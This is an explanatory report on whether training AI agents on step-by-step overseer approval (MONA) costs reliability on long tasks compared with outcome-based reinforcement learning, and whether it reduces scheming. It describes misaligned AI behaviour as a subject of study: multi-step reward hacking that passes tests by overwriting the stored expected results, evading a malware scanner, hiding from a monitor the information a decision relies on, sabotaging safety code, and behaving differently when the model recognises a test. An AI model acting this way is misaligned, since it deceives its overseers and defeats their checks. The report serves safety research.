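# The reliability cost of step-level approval compared with outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks

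## What is the difference between rewarding outcomes and approving steps?

AI agents are programs, today mostly built on large language models, that carry out a task by taking one action after another and reading the result of each. Developers train many coding and research agents by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a whole task, a check at the end decides whether it succeeded, and training then makes all the actions in that attempt more likely or less likely. Some AI safety researchers have proposed step-level approval instead. A person or another model, called the overseer, judges how useful each action looks when the agent proposes it, and training uses only those judgements, not what happens later. The researchers hope this would make AIs less likely to scheme, which means behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals afterwards. However,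 it may also make agents less capable, because they may become good at long tasks largely by learning from results.

### A bug repair in 500 steps

Suppose a billing program charges some customers twice, and a coding agent has to fix it. The agent opens the bug report, searches the code, reads files, edits some of them, runs the program and reads the error messages. At action 40 it finds the file that contains the fault. At action 212 it edits the wrong function, at action 260 it notices and undoes the edit, and at action 431 it makes the correct edit. It stops after 500 actions, and a test suite (a set of small programs that check how the billing code behaves) runs on the result.

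Each of these actions is a step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending wherever the agent receives a reward or a response that it could take into account in its next move. A command, an edit or a turn of conversation is therefore one step, however much text the model writes in it. The state at a given step is the information the agent has at that point, here the bug report and everything since. The whole sequence from step 1 to step 500 is a trajectory. A reward is a number that the trainer assigns to a step, and reinforcement learning trains the model to take highly rewarded actions more often.

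If the tests pass, outcome-based training gives a reward of 1 at step 500 and, in its simplest form, credits that reward to all 500 steps. It therefore reinforces the mistaken edit at step 212 as much as the correct edit at step 431. If the tests fail, it discourages the useful discovery at step 40 as much as every other step.

One attempt therefore gives almost no information about any single step, so training relies on many attempts. Suppose the agent tries the repair many times, half of the attempts include the search from step 40, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. Trainers usually subtract the average success rate, here 50%, before they assign credit. Attempts with the search then score +0.1 on average and those without it score −0.1, so training makes the search more likely even though nobody judged that step. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which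 steps caused a success or a failure, and it gets harder as tasks get longer because one number has to cover more steps.

With step-level approval, the overseer reads the history up to step 212, sees an edit to a function that has nothing to do with billing, and gives it 0.2 out of 1. Step 212 receives only that score, whether or not the tests pass 288 steps later. Step 40 gets a high score on the first attempt. The trainer now has 500 scores per attempt instead of one, but each is only as good as the overseer's judgment. If the overseer finds the wrong edit plausible and gives it 0.8, training reinforces it. If the overseer regularly marks down a slow but useful habit, such as reproducing the bug before touching the code, the agent learns to drop the habit, and failed tests won't correct this because they don't affect the scores.

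### The two objectives in symbols

Write $s_i$ for the state at step $i$, $\pi$ for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state), $r$ for the reward and $T$ for the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big).$$

The sum adds up the rewards of all later steps, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the task might continue, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. In the bug repair, every reward before step 500 is zero, so the choice of action at step 40 depends entirely on the sum. With $\gamma=1$, the agent should choose whatever gives the best chance that the tests eventually pass. Even with $\gamma=0.99$, step 1 would receive only $0.99^{499}$ of the final reward, or about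 0.7%.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its objective is

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The objective no longer includes rewards from later steps, so the agent can learn foresight only through the overseer's estimate. In the bug repair, $r^{I}$ is zero for the first 499 steps, so approval alone trains them. The test result can still serve as the immediate reward for step 500, but it trains only that step. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, the two objectives would lead to equally good policies, so how much reliability is lost by switching to approval depends on how wrong the estimates are and how the errors accumulate.

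The optimization horizon is the number of steps, including the current one, whose rewards count when a given step is trained. MONA sets it to one, while ordinary reinforcement learning sets it to 500 for step 1 of the bug repair. A trainer can also choose a value in between, for example by counting the rewards of the next ten steps and having the overseer judge the position reached after them. Unlike a discount, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, the horizon removes all influence of rewards beyond a fixed step. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, MONA researcher David Lindner described changing the number of steps as a way to move along the trade-off between safety and performance.

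Farquhar and colleagues require that an approval score for a step not depend on observing what the step led to. The overseer may think for a long time, hear the agent's explanation or commission research, as long as the score remains a forecast. The rule is slightly unclear for immediate results. The paper's causal diagram has approval depend on the state directly after the action, which would let an overseer see a command's output before scoring the command, but not what the agent does with that output.

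### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Unlike ordinary outcome-based training, MONA scores earlier steps without using information about how the task turned out, and it does not pass credit from later steps back to earlier ones. A trainer can make either change without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Credit flows back from later steps | Each step is trained on its own reward only |
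|---|---|---|
| **Outcome information enters the reward** | Outcome-only training; step rewards added to outcome reward | Approval computed from outcomes, with a one-step horizon |
| **Outcome information stays out** | Ordinary reinforcement learning on step rewards from an overseer | Step-level approval with a one-step horizon (MONA) |

In the bug-repair example, outcome-only training uses the test result to reward all 500 steps. This is still true if the trainer adds step rewards, such as a small bonus whenever the agent reproduces the bug or makes the code compile. These bonuses can speed up learning, but an experiment that adds them is weak evidence about how much reliability MONA would lose, because it keeps the outcome reward that MONA removes.

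Ordinary reinforcement learning on step rewards is the method most often mistaken for the safety proposal. The overseer scores each step on seeing it, without consulting the tests, but training maximizes the sum of the scores. Suppose that at step 90 the agent writes an over-optimistic progress note in the project's log, and the overseer reads it and scores the next 410 steps more generously. Training reinforces the note because it raised the sum. The agent has learned to manipulate its evaluation even though there is no outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through several steps that together do something the designer did not want. With a one-step horizon, step 90 receives only its own score, so training does not reinforce the note for raising later scores.

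The remaining combination cuts the flow of credit between steps but lets the outcome affect the approval. To score step 90, the trainer has a frozen copy of a model finish the repair, runs the tests and uses the result as the approval for that step. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this, and the unwanted strategies came back because the agent learned to steer the frozen model. They arrange ways of constructing approval along a scale, and the rows of the table are its two ends. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next, which is how they think of the approval in their main experiments. At the far end, the overseer plays the whole task out in the real environment and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

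In the main comparison, both arms received the same rewards, including one for the final code or loan decision. They differed only in whether that final reward also counted toward training the earlier step. This isolates the effect of passing reward back to earlier steps, but it does not show what an agent loses when training leaves out the final result altogether.

### Where the proposal came from

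In 2014, Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano recognized from the start that such an agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so it misses brilliant moves that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues describe the proposal's conceptual target as similar to their own.

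Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought gave the contrast its present vocabulary in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that follow a task breakdown people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, and at the other are systems that developers optimize end to end on final results. They favoured the process end partly for practical reasons, since nobody can wait thirty years to check a thirty-year forecast, and partly for safety, since they argued that a capable system will eventually game any outcome measure. They also conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric.

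Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model that imitated human-written solutions and a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among the right answers, the reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of cases for the first model and 19.8% for the second. The paper also makes the general safety argument that if training rewards each action on its own evaluation, an agent gains nothing from an action that corrupts future evaluations. A footnote extends the distinction from reasoning steps to any sequence of actions.

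A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. When this model picked the best of many candidate solutions, 78.2% of its picks were correct on a sample of test problems, clearly more than for a reward model trained on final answers. They concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

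Steven Byrnes described the safety version as a procedure the same year in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. The AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world, then proposes a step. Occasionally, a person stops the run before the step happens and judges how reasonable it looks. That judgment becomes a training signal that applies only to what the AI did since the previous step. Byrnes later noted that MONA is another name for the same idea.

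### Why the mathematics results do not settle it

"Process supervision" involves a score for each step in both the mathematics papers and the safety proposal, but the two have little else in common. Lightman and colleagues used their scores to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so they did not have to consider whether credit flows back to earlier steps. The people who labelled the steps also knew the correct final answer. That does little harm in a study of arithmetic and algebra, but it makes their labels quite different from those of an overseer who judges step 212 of a repair without knowing how the repair ends.

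Uesato and colleagues came closer to step-level approval. One of their training methods treated "each step as an individual episode". The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. The horizon was therefore one step, and no step gained credit from later ones. But the annotators whose labels trained the reward model could see the reference solution and the model's entire attempt when they marked the first serious mistake.

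More recent process reward models have often moved further from approval, because human labels are expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Monte Carlo estimation among the common ways to build step labels automatically. In this method, the trainer stops a solution after, say, its third step, has a model complete it many times, and labels that step with the share of completions that reach the right answer. The label looks like a judgement of the step, but it is calculated entirely from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues do not count such labels as approval.

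Step-level approval does not let the overseer judge a step by how the task turns out, and this matters more for agents than for mathematics. A competent reader can usually tell whether a line of algebra is right by itself. It is harder to tell whether an agent should have opened a particular file at step 57. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work that the correctness of a single action in agent tasks is not clear-cut, and that designers of process reward models estimate it from eventual outcomes. An overseer who cannot use that estimate has to judge each step without the information that developers of agents have found most useful.

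Reinforcement learning theory uses the term "process supervision" differently. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the learner sees the true reward of every step under process supervision and only the total under outcome supervision. In both cases, it tries to maximize the total. An overseer's approval, by contrast, is a guess about that total, and under MONA the learner does not maximize the sum of approvals.

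This report uses "process-based supervision" only in the AI safety sense, to mean training on step-level approval with no reward from the final outcome. "Step reward" means any reward attached to a single step, including rewards estimated by Monte Carlo methods.

### Reliability, and the question

Reliability here means the probability that an agent completes a task of a given length correctly, measured over repeated attempts. If the agent attempts the 500-step repair 100 times and produces a correct billing program in 80 of them, its reliability on that task is 80%. An agent that passes the tests by weakening them receives the reward but fails the task, so a method can lower measured reward while improving reliability. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to achieve less observed reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", yet MONA produced better programs in their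 coding experiment, where the agent wrote its own tests.

Researchers have very different expectations of how step-level approval will affect performance. Lightman and colleagues reported a gain in mathematics but said that nobody knew how far it would generalize. Byrnes thought the method could leave an AI that would otherwise be powerful enough to be dangerous unable to do anything significant, though he tied that view to a particular picture of how such an AI would learn. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still produce strongly superhuman agents, but they do not recommend it for today's systems, whose failures they regard as detectable and fixable. Their experiments with language models used two-step tasks.

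Coding and research agents have become more reliable on long tasks since 2024. The question is how much of that gain would remain if developers trained them only on approval of each step, not on the result.

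## Why would approving steps make scheming less likely?

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that scheming requires three conditions. The model must understand its situation, including that it is in training. It must have a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is the period over which an action's consequences can affect training. And it must conclude that scoring well now will serve that goal by giving it or other AIs more power later. In the 500-step bug repair, the episode is the whole task under outcome reward and a single step under step-level approval with a one-step horizon.

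Supporters of step-level approval claim that outcome reward teaches agents long plans the overseer would reject, and that training over long stretches makes long-range goals more likely. A proof and some experiments support the first claim, but that claim concerns bad behaviour that training rewards, whereas a schemer behaves well in training.

### How outcome reward teaches a plan nobody would approve

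Suppose the tests for the billing program compare each invoice with a stored list of correct totals. At step 120 the agent moves the list into a folder that the billing program overwrites whenever it runs, and explains that this is tidier. At step 350 it runs the program, which replaces the list with its own faulty totals. The tests now pass, but the program still charges customers twice. Farquhar and colleagues count a strategy as multi-step reward hacking when it needs at least two steps that would not be enough on their own, as this one does.

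If honest repairs pass the tests in 50% of attempts and the trick passes in 90%, outcome-based training makes step 120 more common, even if nobody knows what the step is for. With a one-step horizon, the only reward for step 120 is the overseer's score for moving a list. If that score is 0.3 and reading the billing code gets 0.6, training makes the move rarer. This happens even if the overseer never discovers the trick, because the step looks less useful than the alternatives.

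Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this stops working once agents use strategies that people cannot follow. Training against a monitor can make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and outcome-based training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code to evade it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, so the agent would have no reason to learn to do it.

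The argument requires the overseer to like the setup step slightly less than the honest alternative. Filan pressed David Lindner on this point in an interview, using the MONA coding experiment, in which a model writes tests and then code to pass them. Filan pointed out that if the overseer scored tests only for correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and training would not discourage them. Lindner agreed, though he expected the model not to start out writing trivial tests. He thought the language model that scored the tests had probably favoured thorough ones a little, despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers a slight preference for thorough tests realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests odd.

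### Theorem 3.1

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and for the quantities that training maximizes (utility nodes). An agent has an instrumental control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. The paper uses a known test, under which the incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to a utility node.

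In the diagram, $s_i$ stands for the state that action $a_i$ leads to. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward is a utility node, so for every later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent control incentives over every state and reward until the task ends. At step 120, the agent therefore has an incentive to control the state of the project at step 350 and the test result at step 500. Under MONA, action $a_i$ has only two utility nodes, the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$. An arrow runs from the action to the state it produces, and one runs from that state to each reward. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states back to either reward. It follows (Theorem 3.1) that the agent's control incentives at a given step cover only the state its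 action produces and the two rewards for that step.

The proof assumes that later states don't affect a step's score. If the overseer waits to see how the repair goes before scoring step 120, that assumption fails and the incentive returns, as it did in the experiment with the frozen model.

The theorem is also about what training rewards, and an agent can still do things that training does not reward. Farquhar and colleagues explain how in an appendix section called "No Guarantees". A setup step might score well for some unrelated reason, leaving the agent only a short way from the rest of the hack. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because strategies that look good for a long time but are actually bad are hard to find by accident. That judgement is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

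### Approval still rewards looking good

A MONA agent has an incentive to control the approval $r_i^A$. It gains by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. A chatbot that flatters its users does this in one step, and MONA does not prevent it. In the coding experiment, models sometimes wrote programs that simply listed the expected answer for each test. This is also a one-step trick, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty on long programs.

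Lindner replies that an agent has fewer ways to deceive the overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, the agent can also gradually move into situations that people do not understand, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement. He expects multi-step hacking to be the more severe problem in future systems and much harder to fix. This argument holds only if steps stay small. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage, and they admit that this may be a severe limit, of unknown size, for strongly superhuman agents.

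The kind of failure that remains also matters. Carlsmith compares software written to impress a naive supervisor with software written to embezzle money without the supervisor noticing. A weak overseer could miss either, but only the embezzler is working against the company. An agent that cares only about its next approval score would produce the first kind of work, which may be useless, while a schemer might produce both.

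### Do longer episodes lead to longer goals?

The other claim is about which goals a model ends up with. Carlsmith considers training on month-long episodes, so that an action's consequences a month later still affect the model. A model that only wants reward within the episode then has a motive to help someone seize control of the reward process, if doing so would increase its reward within the month. Models that are not schemers therefore behave more like schemers as episodes get longer, and a one-step horizon leaves them very little time for such a plan to succeed.

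It is less clear that long episodes produce goals that extend beyond the episode. Training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about next year. It even penalizes a model that gives up reward this month for something it wants next year, unless the model is already scheming. The same is true of five-minute episodes. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on them has more practice reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better, so it would need to change less to become a schemer. He also suspects that a model that already cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future, but he calls this intuition very hazy and cannot justify it. He does not estimate the size of the effect.

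Carlsmith's next argument raises a problem for MONA. Waiting a year to see whether an AI has raised a company's profits is impractical, so a developer might use short episodes and reward the AI based on an assessment of whether its behaviour will raise profits in the long run. These assessments closely resemble MONA's approval scores. Carlsmith thinks such training also risks producing schemers. It teaches the model to think about the distant future, and how far ahead the model looks depends on how far ahead the overseer looks, not on the length of the episode. The assessments are also noisier than real results. An overseer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm, and so may unintentionally reward a goal nobody wanted.

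Carlsmith gives a partial answer in the same discussion. If the overseer judges long-term effects well and is hard to manipulate, a model can score as well by pursuing the intended goal as by gaming the scores, and pursuing the goal directly saves it the effort of thinking about the overseer. He still concludes that both long episodes and short episodes aimed at long-term results make the goals behind scheming more likely.

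He does not conclude that long tasks require dangerous AIs. In one of his examples, a person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, and has an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognize good next steps but not invent them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. If the person is a poor judge, the result is a plan that looks good and fails, which is better than a plan for taking power. He accepts several worries about this approach, including that developers may not be able to control which goals a model learns, that someone could easily turn such an AI into a long-term planner, and that it may not be competitive with AIs trained directly on long tasks.

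### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

Richard Ngo argued against relying on this in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*. An overseer who scores step 120 has to predict how the rest of the repair will go. To score well, the agent has to anticipate that prediction, so it has to think about the rest of the repair too. Short-sighted training can therefore still produce an agent that plans ahead.

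He supported this with a piece of mathematics. Let $q(s,a)$ be the overseer's score for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Define a reward

$$R(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}q(s',a')\Big].$$

An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of $R$ over the whole task has the same best policy as an agent that maximizes $q$ one step at a time, because the amount subtracted at each step cancels the score the agent can expect at the next one. So for any approval scheme, some ordinary long-horizon reward favours the same behaviour.

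The result is correct but weaker than it looks. It holds for any way of scoring actions, including random numbers, so it does not show that the rewards developers write are as safe as approval scores. The subtraction also removes exactly what an agent would gain by steering towards high-scoring situations, and ordinary rewards contain no such correction. Supporters of approval add that a small mistake in an outcome reward can make an extreme plan score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval usually makes the agent choose a slightly worse action, because an overseer who sees an extreme step will normally reject it.

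Ngo answers that an overseer can be wrong about the future as well as the present. Filan described an example from the essay to Lindner. An AI is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The continuation is pro-AI propaganda, but the person doesn't recognize it, or mainly notices that it would sell, and so approves the paragraph. This rewards the first step of a long, bad plan, even though no outcome affected the score.

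Elsewhere in the interview, Lindner said that a bad strategy would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one. He thought a superhuman AI might find a way to do this, but that training would not push it to look for one and that the strategies it found by default would probably look bad. The disagreement depends on how overseers judge steps. If they rely on rules and habits, such as never altering the expected results of a test, an odd step scores badly whatever its outcome. If they score each step by the outcome they predict, their mistakes can mislead training much as a faulty outcome reward would. Training an agent that plans better than its overseer probably requires the overseer to rely more on prediction. Ngo's objection may therefore be strongest for the overseers who would preserve the most reliability on long tasks.

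### What approval does about a model that is already scheming

AI safety researchers often distinguish outer misalignment, where training rewards bad behaviour, from inner misalignment, where a model acquires a bad goal that training never rewarded. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA is mostly about outer misalignment. Scheming is usually a form of inner misalignment, and it typically starts with goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training rewards but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. The MONA researchers have said that their method targets reward hacking, does not address goal misgeneralization directly, and can help with scheming only indirectly.

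Approval scores cannot easily expose a schemer. Carlsmith points out that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to game its training, so models that want quite different things could take the same well-approved steps. Approval can remove cheating that is already present. In the MONA team's experiment, a simple simulated agent that pushes blocks around a grid started with a policy that already cheated, and MONA training removed the cheating. But if a schemer never cheated in front of the overseer, the training would have no cheating to remove.

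Approval may help indirectly by keeping a model's reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of scheming. In one MONA experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. Changing only the nationality changed the decisions under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA.

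However, the monitor did not cause the model to hide the information. The MONA team later found that in one run they had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. Outcome reward can therefore teach a model to hide the information it uses even when no monitor punishes openness, which makes readable reasoning harder to rely on.

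### Evidence from larger models

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in its production training environments can lead to wider misalignment. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated situations, including by trying to sabotage code for AI safety research. This is close to what supporters of approval fear, because rewarding the model for passing checks also changed its behavior elsewhere. But the researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

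In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, rose during a training run focused on capabilities. A model needs something like this awareness to behave well only when someone is checking, but it can recognize a test without having a hidden goal.

Neither study compared its model with one trained on step-level approval. Farquhar and colleagues did compare the two kinds of training, but they measured reward hacking, mostly in small tasks, and not scheming. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model each way until they were equally capable, then measure how often each one schemed. Until that is done, the only support for the claim that approval reduces scheming is the argument about incentives and a less certain one about which goals models learn.

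Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents anticipated MONA, has argued that training on an overseer's evaluations is about as risky as training a model to imitate people, and possibly more competitive. He has also said he would quickly change his mind if there were signs that it increased the risk of deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training because it is scheming) at a fixed level of capability. Capability has to be held fixed because, if an agent schemes less only because it is worse at long plans, a developer could get much the same benefit by training a smaller model.

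## What has outcome-based training added to coding and research agents, and how much of it is real?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has roughly doubled the scores of some open coding agents compared with supervised training alone, in which a model imitates example transcripts. Step-level approval would put this gain at risk. The best evidence comes from studies that test the same model before and after training, and most of it concerns coding. The leading commercial agents have improved far more, but their developers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from outcome-based training. At least one recent model also cheated so often that its testers could not settle on a score.

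### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model trained only to predict text, and used reinforcement learning on math, coding and logic problems to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program checked each final answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the content of its reasoning.

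During training, the share of 2024 AIME problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students.

The 62-point rise overstates what outcome reward added, because the starting score belongs to a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base by more conventional training, scored 39.2%, so the gain over that model is about 39 points. Some of that gain came late in the run, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

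The base model may also have contributed more than it seems. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages it learned from contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely. On this account, outcome reward mostly taught the model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which is still a gain in reliability. The DeepSeek team also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the same competition, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version, so the method works without examples from earlier reasoning models.

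The team also explained why it did not use process reward models. Steps in general reasoning have no clear boundaries, and it is hard to tell whether an unfinished argument is correct so far. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. The team also wrote that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes more computing. These reasons come from the team's own failed attempts rather than a measured comparison, and the team warns that the failures do not show the approach cannot work.

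These reasons carry different weight for agents. An agent's commands have clear boundaries, so its work is easy to divide into steps, but judging each step is still hard. The worry about reward hacking applies to any overseer that is itself a model, whether it judges steps or final answers. On reasoning problems, the team also avoided learned scorers of final answers.

R1-Zero's gain is limited evidence on this question because no environment responds while the model writes, so its whole answer is one step. A developer using MONA could still reward correct answers and keep the whole gain, though a scheme with no outcome reward would lose it. Evidence of gains on tasks with many steps has to come from agents, and DeepSeek's early results there were modest.

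Coding agents are usually tested on SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and a copy of the project's code, then runs tests on the model's change. Its most common version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 hand-checked Python tasks from 12 projects, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). R1-Zero solved 43.2% of them, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On the Aider-Polyglot coding benchmark, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and DeepSeek-V3 49.6%. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, but it had also gone through several rounds of supervised training. DeepSeek's researchers say they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take so long to run. Without that training, skill at short problems did not carry over to repairing software.

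### Coding agents before and after

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of an agent. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, worked much like the agent in the billing example. It initially scored only 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it often wrote badly formatted commands.

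To fix this, the team ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them. This raised the score to 20.5%. The procedure is supervised training, but it still depends on outcomes because the team used test results to choose the examples. A developer relying only on approval would have to choose them some other way.

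Reinforcement learning followed. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and the reward was 1 if the final change passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for very long attempts. The penalty grew with each step past a threshold, and at the maximum length it cancelled the reward for passing. The trainer then compared each attempt with the other nine:

$$\hat A^{(i)}=\frac{R^{(i)}-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\delta}.$$

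Here $R^{(i)}$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar R$ is the average over the ten attempts, $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts pass and eight fail, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each success then scores +2 and each failure −0.5, and training applies that score to every token the agent wrote in the attempt.

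If all ten attempts fail and none is too long, every attempt scores zero and the trainer drops them all. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all ten about 82% of the time, so it usually learns nothing from that task. This is probably why outcome training needs a fairly capable model to start with. It may also explain why DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME when it tried the method on two early small models, but saw large gains on models of 32 billion parameters and more.

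The score rose to 35.7% after one stage of reinforcement learning and to 39.0% after another, a total gain of 18.5 points over the supervised score. Part of the last 3.3 points may come from the researchers doubling the agent's context window and turn limit in the final stage.

Golubev and colleagues also tested the agent on newer tasks that they had kept out of training. Its score rose from 22.5% after supervised training to 35.0% after reinforcement learning on tasks from May 2025, and from 21.0% to 31.7% on tasks from June. These gains of 11 to 13 points are a better estimate of what outcome reward added than the gain on SWE-bench Verified, because the team used 50 problems from that benchmark to monitor training, which could have tilted its choices slightly towards it. Scores on the newer sets are noisier, though. In the final stage, the score fell by 1.5 points on the May set and rose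 by 0.5 on the June set, both within the noise.

In the same results, the agent could solve more tasks after reinforcement learning and solved them more consistently. After supervised training, it solved 43.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in ten attempts and averaged 20.5% on a single attempt, so it succeeded on about 48% of its attempts at tasks it could solve at all. After reinforcement learning, it solved 58.4% of tasks at least once and succeeded on about 67% of its attempts at those tasks. The two improvements contributed about equally to the higher score, and step-level approval could lose either one.

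Other teams report gains of different sizes. Golubev and colleagues list DeepSWE, trained from Qwen3-32B, as rising from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DeepSWE was rewarded only for completing the task. SkyRL-Agent, trained from the smaller Qwen3-14B, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from about 32% to 42.0% on a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. The 42.0% is the peak of a training curve, and picking the highest point tends to overstate a result.

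| Model and source | Reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, *DeepSeek-R1* | Correct answer and format | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Golubev and colleagues | Tests pass, minus length penalty | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5%* | 39.0% |
| Same model | Same | New tasks, May 2025 | 22.5%* | 35.0% |
| Same model | Same | New tasks, June 2025 | 21.0%* | 31.7% |
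| Qwen3-32B (DeepSWE) | Task completed | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, *SWE-Universe* | Tests pass | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% (peak) |

*After supervised training on successful attempts and before reinforcement learning.

These studies use a typical reward. In their survey of the field, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend running the tests as the main reward for this kind of work and adding other signals only as support, for instance when tests are too resource-intensive to run often.

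Research agents are harder to assess than coding agents, because tests can check code but no program can reliably grade a literature review or a new research idea. DeepSeek's researchers gave writing as an example of a task with no dependable reward, and for such tasks they used human-written examples and only a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning. Outcome reward may have helped research agents to search, run code and analyse data, where results are easier to check, but the coding results do not show how much it helped with the rest of their work.

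### The growth in time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, runs an AI agent on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

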